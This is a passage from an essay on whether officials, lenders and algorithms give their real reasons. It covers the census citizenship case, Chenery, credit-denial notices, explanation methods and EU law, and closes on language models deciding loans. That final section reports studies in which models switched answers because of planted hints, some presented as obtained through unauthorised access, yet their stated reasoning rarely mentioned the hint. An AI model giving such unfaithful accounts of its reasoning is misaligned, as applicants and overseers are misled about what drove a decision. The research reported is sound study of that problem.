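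The most serious difference is scale. Suppose 100 officers each decide 100 applications a year, and ten of the officers are biased against foreign-sounding names. Their bias can affect 1,000 applications. If one model with the same bias replaces all the officers, it can affect all 10,000. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that even an arbitrary criterion becomes a moral problem when many institutions use the same system, because it can shut the same people out everywhere. Many officers can also share a bias, as the difference between Vuković and Horvat suggests, so their prejudices won't always cancel out. But an applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may get a fairer officer next time.

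The same uniformity makes a model easier to test than a judge. A judge who has decided Vuković's case can't forget it before deciding Horvat's. Spamann and Klöhn needed 32 judges to detect a very large effect, and they still couldn't say which judges it had influenced. An office can run one application through a model a thousand times, change only the applicant's name, and run it a thousand more times. "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, similarly argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided that the law requires their owners to keep records and allow examination.

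This test only works if somebody suspects the right factor, and changing a name while leaving a school or postcode alone may miss a bias that works through several details together. The tester also needs the version of the model that made the decision, and the instructions and data it received. Ruth will usually have none of these. Whether an official or a machine refuses her, she can reasonably expect a letter that gives a specific ground she can dispute. But if a machine refused her, the office can also check whether that ground made the difference, so it has less excuse for not knowing.

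## The census question and the rule against contrived reasons

The federal judges who left the defendant's character out of their opinions may not have known that it had influenced them. But an official who invents a reason knows she acted on a different one, and her emails and letters may prove it. The US Supreme Court had an unusually full set of such documents when it decided whether the government could ask every household about citizenship.

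### How the citizenship question got its reason

The American Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years. The results determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and affect how the government divides federal money. According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), all but one of the censuses between 1820 and 2000 asked at least some people about their citizenship or birthplace. The 2010 census did not. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship.

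Ross said the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections. This was plausible, because lawyers who claim that an electoral map weakens a minority's votes usually have to show how many adult citizens in an area belong to that minority. But the Census Bureau's experts had unanimously advised against the question, according to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that government experts expected the census to miss about 6.5 million people because many immigrants would refuse to take part. A group of states, cities and organisations sued.

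In June 2018 the government gave the trial court the documents that Ross had considered, including the Justice Department's letter. Soon afterwards it added a memo in which Ross said he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the file must be incomplete, and the judge ordered the government to complete it. The new documents and officials' testimony revealed the order of events:

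1. Ross began trying to restore the question a week after taking office in February 2017, with no concern for voting rights, according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).
2. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither made a request.
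3. The policy director asked staff whether Ross could restore the question without a request from anyone.
4. Ross contacted the Attorney General himself, and the Justice Department's civil rights division then became interested.
5. The Justice Department sent its request in December 2017, in a letter that drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. It later declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

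Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, and the four other conservative justices held that the Constitution and the census statute allowed the question and that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably. But Roberts and the four liberal justices rejected the voting-rights rationale, the only one Ross had stated, because it "seems to have been contrived", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" and that judicial review would otherwise be "an empty ritual", according to NWPB.

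This was a narrow exception. Courts normally examine only the explanation an agency gave at the time and the documents behind it, and inquire into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. An agency is also allowed to have political reasons that it doesn't mention. Ross lost because the evidence suggested that voting rights had not been a reason at all. His policy director had asked about acting without a request, which also suggests that Ross would have wanted the question even if the voting-rights argument had failed.

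The Court sent the decision back to Ross's department, which could have offered another explanation. The administration abandoned the question two weeks later, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this probably made the remaining lawsuits moot.

The majority never said what Ross's real reason was. The challengers had pointed to a 2015 study by Thomas Hofeller, a Republican expert on drawing electoral maps, who concluded that citizenship data could help Republicans and non-Hispanic white voters. The majority did not rely on that study. The judges could reject the stated reason without finding the true one, but the public never got the genuine justification that Roberts had called for.

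### The case for accepting a lawful reason

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate explanation was sincere. He thought a judge who already distrusted the administration could make ordinary facts look like a conspiracy, and that opponents of other policies would now search for pretexts. WRAL quotes Justice Samuel Alito as writing that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

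The dissenters had a point, because new ministers arrive with policies they want and their lawyers then look for a legal basis. That order of events does little by itself to show that the stated reason is contrived. A grants officer who starts from a hunch and then tests it against the rules has also reached her conclusion first. And if the law allows the question and the stated reason supports it, striking the decision down may only lead the next Secretary to put less in writing.

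But besides showing that a decision is lawful, an explanation helps people challenge it. Opponents of the question spent months disputing whether it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. If Ross would have gone ahead anyway, winning that argument would not have changed his mind, just as Ruth would prepare the wrong appeal if her refusal letter gave a false reason. Krotoszynski contrasts federal judges, who serve for life, with elected politicians, who often say one thing and do another. That contrast doesn't excuse a Secretary who serves an elected president, because voters can hold a government to account for its reasons only if they know them.

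### Chenery and reasons that come too late

American courts had policed agencies' reasons in another way since the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. Other holders could convert such shares into shares of the new company, but the Commission made the managers give theirs up for what they had paid, plus interest. Although it accepted that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price, it believed that earlier court decisions on managers' duties barred them from profiting.

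The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, would not uphold it on that basis because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. The Court called it "immaterial" that the Commission could have made findings to justify the order. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that judges are more lenient elsewhere. They regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may uphold a ruling that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons.

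The Commission then reconsidered the case, heard no new evidence, and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. This time it based the order on its own experience. An appeal court overturned the order again, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The managers had gained a four-year delay and a better explanation. Future companies benefited more because they now knew the actual policy and could challenge it.

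Frankfurter was not completely open himself. In a letter to the Chief Justice (Frankfurter, 1943), he agreed that the case would have been totally different if the Commission had turned its experience into a general rule. He wrote that he had indicated this "by innuendo rather than explicitly" because the Commission might otherwise take it as a hint to issue such a rule. By the definitions in Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity*, he could be sincere without being fully candid.

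The Supreme Court applied *Chenery* in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). DACA, a 2012 programme, protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and allowed them to work. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme in a short memo that called it unlawful. A judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to expand on it. Nine months after Duke ended the programme, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, let the decision stand and wrote a second memo with new policy reasons.

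Roberts, again with the four liberal justices, refused to consider Nielsen's new reasons because she had offered them in support of Duke's earlier decision instead of making a new one. Duke's memo did not justify the decision by itself, because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how much people relied on the programme. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule should exclude arguments that lawyers invent for a court case, but not an explanation by the official in charge.

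The *Chenery* rule concerns when an agency gives its reasons, while the census ruling is about whether those reasons are sincere. Nielsen's reasons came too late, even if she believed them all. Ross's reason would have passed the *Chenery* test because it appeared in the memo that announced his decision. It was post hoc only in that he seems to have made up his mind before anyone on his staff proposed that reason.

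Roberts wrote in *Regents* that considering only reasons given at the time helps people trust that they aren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit. But timing is only a rough guide to whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Courts that rely on it will exclude some honest explanations because they were given later, and will accept any pretext that officials gave when they made the decision.

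### Whether public reasons have to be sincere

Legal scholars had already debated whether officials, mostly judges, must believe the reasons they state. In "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), David Shapiro argued that every other restraint on judges depends on candour, because statutes and precedents do little to restrain a judge who can believe one thing about them and write another. He also thought candour promotes trust and reduces cynicism. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, quotes Shapiro's question about who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor", and answers that almost nobody would, though perhaps more people than one might expect.

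Schwartzman wanted a duty that did not depend on such benefits, so he bases it on what judges owe the people over whom they use the state's power. Those people need the actual grounds to test a decision, because refuting a false reason leaves the real one unchallenged. He adds that one honest reason isn't enough if the judge buries it among others she doesn't believe. He allows exceptions in extraordinary cases, such as when a judge has to apply a deeply immoral law.

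In "A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor" (1995), Scott Idleman treated candour as one value that judges must weigh against others, including civility among colleagues, clear precedents and public support for the courts. He thought unanimous or nearly unanimous opinions contributed to that support, so judges might have good reason to hide their disagreements. The retired federal judge Richard Posner (2023) describes a similar motive less approvingly. He writes that judges try to deflect criticism and reassure the other branches of government by saying that they merely apply the law and don't make it.

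Schwartzman calls Idleman's argument about unanimity speculative. The Supreme Court was unanimous when it ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), yet Southern states resisted on a huge scale. It was deeply divided in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, and research published in 2007 found that the ruling had not undermined public confidence in the Court. These examples are inconclusive, because nobody knows how much resistance a divided court would have met in 1954. A court that people ignore can't protect anyone's rights, so Idleman's concern has some moral weight. But his argument about unanimity is mainly about perceived legitimacy, and a false appearance of agreement gives the losing litigant no better reason to accept the result.

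Mathilde Cohen also questions a strict duty of sincerity. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), she asks when legal decision makers may lie. In an article about judges, she concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular value, and that how much reasons empower people depends on how decision makers understand their task. If she is right, the benefits Shapiro expected are uncertain, and a strict duty needs an argument like Schwartzman's.

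Insincerity is easier to defend when the speaker has no power over the listener. *The Case for Insincerity* (2003) considers whether religious citizens may use secular arguments they don't accept to support a law. Their listeners can judge those arguments on their merits and vote as they like, whereas Ruth has to rely on the officer's letter to decide whether to appeal.

Fallon distinguishes minimal obligations of candour, which judges are highly culpable for breaching, from ideals that even the best judges don't fully meet. If the distinction also applies to other officials, Ross seems to have breached a minimal obligation by inventing a reason.

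### Groups without a single motive

A group may have no single motive to be sincere about. Suppose a panel of three decides Ruth's application, and the scheme requires both a low income and proof that she owns the house. The first member thinks she meets both conditions, the second thinks she meets only the income condition, and the third thinks she meets only the ownership condition. The second and third members therefore vote to refuse. But two members think her income is low enough, and two think she has proved ownership. Whichever condition the panel cites in its refusal letter, most of its members believe Ruth meets it.

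Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this kind of conflict in courts with several judges. The panel can still be sincere by writing, "One of us refuses because of your income, and one because you have not proved ownership." Ruth then knows she has to answer only one of the two points to win a majority. Schwartzman similarly argues that judges who disagree can look for a ground each believes is sufficient, or write separately, but shouldn't sign an argument they reject.

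This reply works less well for a legislature with hundreds of members, which may be one reason judges don't hold Congress to its stated reasons. It works well for most agencies, where one official usually signs the decision, as Ross did. Organisations can also have commitments of their own. *Corporate Sincerity (2025)* argues that a company claiming exemption from a general duty because of its values must be sincere about those values. An office's sincerity could depend on whether its staff apply the stated reason in other cases, whatever they privately think.

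### Deciders without intentions

Schwartzman notes that a person who says something without intending to say it is neither sincere nor insincere. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, but a printed template or a scoring formula has neither. Suppose a program refuses Ruth because of her postcode but prints a sentence giving her income as the reason. If nobody in the office knows this, nobody has lied to her, but she is misled just as badly.

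The census ruling would probably not help Ruth. The challengers exposed Ross through evidence of his staff's search for a rationale, but a program doesn't have to search for one. There may be no bad faith to prove, so a court might never look behind the printed reason. When officials adopt a chatbot's reasons, as they did in the dispute behind a 2026 ruling on cancelled humanities grants, a court can still examine what the officials knew. On Thomas's view, Ruth would have no complaint about the printed reason as long as it was lawful and adequate, and no one would examine the postcode.

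Schwartzman's principle would require an officer to take responsibility for the reason by reading the sentence about income and believing that it justified the refusal. But she could sincerely believe this while the postcode still determined who got a grant. His argument that people need to test the actual grounds therefore supports a stricter requirement for software, that someone check whether the stated reason affected the decision. Shapiro's argument supports testing too, because penalties for lying can't restrain a program and the office has to restrain it some other way.

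Idleman's defence of insincerity concerns a judge who weighs the harm of concealing something against the benefit to the court. It doesn't cover this case, because nobody weighed the two before the program printed the wrong reason. If Cohen is right that the value of reasons depends on how deciders understand their task, an office can't assume that a program's reasons will empower applicants just because an official's reasons sometimes do.

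Courts could extend the census ruling slightly to cover such cases, by treating an agency that issues a program's reasons without checking them as having given no explanation. A challenger would then have to show only that nobody had checked the reasons, which is much easier to prove than dishonesty.

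## Reasons for refusing credit on a computed score

American credit law already requires something close to this check. A lender that refuses someone because of a computed score must give as its reasons factors that the score actually used, even if its staff sincerely believe the reasons were different. The duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Senate committee behind the amendment hoped that having to give reasons would discourage discrimination. It also expected applicants to learn where their credit fell short, and to correct lenders who had acted on wrong information.

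### The duty to state the principal reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, now administers the Act through Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* applies the same rules whether an employee or a scoring system assessed the application. A lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant of a refusal, and must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation bans two placebic reasons by name: that she fell short of the lender's internal standards, and that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeal court also rejected "credit references are insufficient", which could have meant too few references or the wrong kind.

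The Federal Reserve Board, which used to write these rules, added an official commentary, and lenders who follow it in good faith are protected from civil liability. When a lender relies on a scoring system, its reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any that was a principal reason. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But if the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender can therefore comply by stating its reasons faithfully, without defending its formula.

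A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit report. Since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, such lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). They must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent applications for credit were among them. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it.

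Those key factors explain a score that another company usually calculates, but the lender may have refused her for something else, such as her income. Under the commentary, the factors don't replace the lender's own reasons, though some people in the industry seem to treat them as if they did. In a thread on a bankers' forum, *Key Factors as Denial Reasons* (2019), one contributor advised looking up the four items on the credit report and wrote, "Those are the reasons for your denial." A lender that copied the list without checking whether those items had led to its refusal would be giving a performative rationale.

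The CFPB later issued two circulars about lenders that use complicated models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the view that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to explain. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the regulation's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons, and said a lender could not tick the nearest one if the real reason was not listed. If a customer's purchases had counted against her, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

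The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* explains that the withdrawals are not necessarily final because the bureau is still reviewing its guidance. Withdrawing the circulars doesn't change the statute, the regulation or the commentary. Lenders must still accurately describe the factors they scored, and the commentary has no exception for models that are hard to explain. The withdrawals probably weaken enforcement and leave lenders with less guidance on how specific a reason has to be when a model uses unusual data.

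### One score, two main reasons

Suppose Ruth, still without her grant, applies to a bank for a loan to pay for the ramp. The bank scores three factors and lends to anyone with at least 115 points. Ruth gets 20 points for credit history, 25 for card use (how much of her credit-card limit she has borrowed) and 30 for recent inquiries (how often she has applied for credit lately). Her total is 75.

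Lenders can choose how to pick the main reason, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare Ruth's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. With either method, the main reason is the factor where she falls furthest below the average.

| Factor | Ruth | Average just above the mark | Ruth's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
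|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Card use | 25 | 40 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 120 | 45 | 120 | 45 |

The main reason is Ruth's credit history under the first method and her card use under the second. Both reasons accurately reflect the model, which scored both factors and gave her few points for each. But they would lead her to act differently. She can do little about a short history except wait, whereas she might be able to pay down her cards within a few months.

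The bank would probably list both factors, which would make the notices more alike. Even then, Ruth is likely to start with the factor listed first, and the bank has no duty to use the method that would help her more.

Ruth would still have been refused if she had matched the average on either one of the two main reasons. Matching the first group's average for credit history would have brought her total to 100, and so would matching the average for card use among all applicants. To find out what would get her the loan, she needs to know the most points she can earn for each factor. Suppose the maximum is 55 for history and 65 for card use. A perfect score for history would bring her to 110, still a refusal, but a perfect score for card use would bring her to 115, just enough for approval. The commentary's two methods measure how Ruth differs from other applicants, which can be a poor guide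 to what would have changed the decision.

### Models that do more than add points

In the first bank's formula, Ruth's card use earns the same 25 points whatever else is in her file. In many machine-learning models, though, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A large card balance might matter little for someone who hasn't applied for credit lately but a great deal for someone who has applied five times this month, so the balance alone isn't worth a fixed number of points.

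Suppose a second bank's model gives a typical applicant 150 points, and the pass mark is again 115. A short credit history lowers the score by 25 points. Heavy card use and frequent inquiries together lower it by 40, but either one alone has no effect. Ruth has all three problems, so she scores 85, which is 65 points below the typical applicant.

There are several ways to divide those 65 points among the three factors. One is to start with Ruth's file, replace a single value with the typical one, and count the points she regains. Another is to start with the typical file, insert one of Ruth's values, and count the points lost. A third is to change the typical file into Ruth's, one value at a time, in every possible order, and average the loss from each value. This average is called the *Shapley value*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings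 among its members. Many explanation tools estimate it.

| Factor | Points regained by correcting it in Ruth's file | Points lost by adding it to a typical file | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Card use | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Card use lowers the score by an average of 20 points across the possible orders of adding items to the file. It lowers the score by 40 points in the half of the orders where the inquiries are already in the file, and has no effect in the other half.

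Ruth's history is the main reason by the second and third methods. Yet with a typical history she would have had 110 points and still no loan, while either typical card use or a typical number of inquiries would have brought her to 125. The first method gives Ruth the best idea of what to change and comes closest to the operative basis, but its figures add up to 105, and she was only 65 points behind. The Shapley values add up to exactly 65, which is one reason analysts like them, but Ruth would ask a different question from the one analysts use them to answer.

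Analysts also have to decide whether "typical" means the average applicant or the average successful one, as with the first bank's formula. They must also decide whether to change one value while leaving related ones alone. Giving a 22-year-old a typical credit history might produce a file with accounts opened before she was born, and the model's score for such a file may mean very little. Another popular tool, LIME, avoids working through every combination by fitting a simple formula to the model's scores for many slightly altered versions of the file. Its results can depend on how large the alterations are.

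In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that common explanation methods often differed on which factors mattered most, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. Someone who controls a model can also design it so that an explanation method shows only innocuous factors.

Under the commentary, lenders may use any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of its two examples. This standard is hard to apply to the second bank's model, which gives no separate points for card use to compare with an average, so the bank has considerable freedom in choosing its method. A more useful rule would require the lender to check each stated reason by correcting that factor in the applicant's file and recording whether the decision changes.

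### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer in Austria identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The explanation she received seemed to contradict that decision.

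The case depended on the disputed meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The right to this information applies to credit scores as well as to the final refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that in 2023 the same court treated a score as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

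Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and explained that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had met its obligation, so CK went to court again. The judge in Vienna saw clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue, because the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal suggested that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

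An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, pointing out that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information.

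The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so the explanation had to match how the company had used the data. If the company had produced two different results, it would have to explain how it had reached the one that counted against her. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so sending her an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

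They did not adopt the expert's list, so CK can see her own data and correct a wrong address, but she can't easily test whether a short summary describes the model accurately. She could perhaps have tested it with the formula and other people's scores, if someone had helped her with the calculations.

The ruling on trade secrets offers a partial solution. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied people access whenever access would expose a trade secret. Instead, a company that considers some of the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A regulator who has the formula could run it on CK's data and compare the result with the company's summary. But the judges described this procedure as a way to decide how much CK may see, and did not require anyone to make that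 comparison.

This judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna, came more than five years after the Austrian ruling of 2019. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were not yet law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them in 2026.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

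The European Commission's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* sets out a separate right, under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

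The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, before the Act was adopted therefore questioned what the article would add to the GDPR, though its author still expected it to be useful. It adds most clearly to the GDPR where an official weighs a system's output along with other evidence, because the GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

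Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 kept the Act's general starting date because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that none of its systems yet counts as high-risk.

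The delay could be longer for systems already in use. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended text, the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the classification rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

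### Whether the notices work

In 1976 the Senate committee wanted notices to expose errors, teach applicants and discourage discrimination. Researchers have found some evidence on the first two aims, but most of it comes from people who had not recently been refused credit.

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in four found an error that could have affected their credit, and about one in five got a report changed after disputing something in it. The score changed for 13 per cent, and for about 5 per cent it rose enough to put them in a better risk category. Disputes can clearly succeed, but a refused applicant has only a letter and no expert to help her. A brief reason such as "delinquent credit obligations" helps her find an error only if she gets her credit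 report and recognises that the debt isn't hers.

Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman tested whether information about credit changes behaviour (*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, 2021). They studied more than 400,000 people with student loans, some of whom were told by message that they could look up their credit score. A year later, the people who had been messaged were slightly less likely than the rest to have overdue accounts and had slightly higher scores. The messages did not explain a refusal, so the experiment supports the committee's hope about education only indirectly.

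People can also prefer one explanation to another without understanding it better. In a 2022 study, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who had seen none, but no better than those who had seen causal ones. Yet people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted them more. A bank that asked its customers which notice they preferred could easily choose one they liked more but understood no better.

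There is little evidence on whether people who act on the stated reasons get credit next time, which is what Ruth would most want to know. Lenders could check this in their own records. If many applicants corrected the factors in their notices and were refused again, the notices would be poor advice, even if every stated reason accurately reflected the model.

Notices are weakest at revealing discrimination. Ruth can't tell from the stated reason "length of residence" whether the bank's formula refuses immigrants more often than other people with the same repayment record. The duty to give reasons may still deter a lender from using a factor it would be embarrassed to disclose.

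### Knowing how to pass

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for a simpler approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A lender can tell an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. A program produces this explanation by searching for the smallest change in her data that would reverse the result. In their view, people can use such explanations to understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without the lender revealing its algorithm or the applicant having to study it.

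Counterfactual explanations also have an advantage in faithfulness, because anyone with access to the model can check one by making the change and running the application again. At the second bank, "You would have had the loan with typical card use" is true whichever method the bank uses to divide up the 65 points.

But "You would have had the loan with a typical number of inquiries" is equally true, so the bank has the same choice as the daycare office. The "smallest" change depends on how the program compares unlike things, such as $1,000 of debt with six months of credit history. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan also pointed out that a change in an applicant's data is different from an action she can take. If Ruth raises her income by taking a better-paid job, she will have spent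 less time with her current employer, which may lower her score. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she applies again. Lenders could reduce these problems by giving several counterfactuals, limiting them to changes the applicant can realistically make, and promising to honour them for a fixed period.

Even then, Ruth would know how to pass without knowing whether the rule is justified. Suppose a model marks people down for shopping at discount stores. "Shop elsewhere and we will lend to you" would be faithful and easy to follow, but she could still reasonably object that she shouldn't have to change where she shops. Vredenburgh's right to explanation would let her ask what justifies the rule. Selbst and Barocas similarly argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people also need to know why a model's rules are what they are, and proposed that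 developers document the choices they made in building it.

In 2008 American Express cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, a businessman in Atlanta, from $10,800 to $3,800. The company explained in a letter that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor record of repayment. The letter didn't name the shops, so Johnson could not have used it to restore his limit. But it disclosed the rule, which he and many others thought unfair. The following year, Congress ordered a study of the practice. A counterfactual explanation that told him how much to pay off would have been more useful to him as a borrower, and might have spared the company the dispute over its rule.

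Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that applicants are badly placed to judge a scoring rule anyway. To know whether shopping habits predict repayment, Johnson would have needed data on thousands of other customers, which a regulator can demand but he can't. That is a good reason to have regulators examine the rules, but complaints from people like Johnson are one way regulators learn which rules to examine. A lender should therefore tell an applicant both what change would have reversed the refusal and which factors counted most against her, including those she can't change. A lender that uses a scorecard can list these factors easily, but one that gives the whole application to a language model may not know what they are.

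## Language models that decide loans and job applications

A lender that gives a whole application to a language model still gets reasons, because the model writes them along with the decision. For Ruth's loan application, it might write a page that reads much like a loan officer's notes, weighing her income against her debts and ending with "REJECT". But since 2023, researchers have repeatedly changed models' decisions by altering a detail that the stated reasoning then didn't mention.

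### How a model produces a decision and its reasons

A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and picks one. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written, then adjust it to give answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. A lender might instruct such a model to act as an experienced loan officer, reason step by step, and finish with "APPROVE" or "REJECT". The step-by-step text before the answer is called the *chain of thought*.

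The model calculates every word, including "REJECT", from the text before it. Reasons written after the decision therefore can't have influenced it, but reasons written before it can. The application is also part of that text, and any detail in it can affect which points appear in the reasoning and how much weight they get. Nothing in this process checks whether the stated reasons match the calculation that produced them.

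A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model has given its actual reasons. The model learned from its training text what loan assessments look like, so it will write about debt and income whether or not they determined the decision. The shoppers did something similar when they cited quality to explain their choice between identical stockings.

Many newer systems, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses how the two can differ in what they mention. An applicant would normally see only the answer.

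### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They biased some prompts toward a particular answer, either by making "(A)" the correct answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that had followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

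Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Chua and Evans (2025) explain in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that a model's full internal process may be too complex for anyone to work out. A researcher can instead insert one cue, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model's stated reasoning describes that influence.

Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as the correct answer, obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and DeepSeek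 19 per cent. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it left out the hint, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be an honest one.

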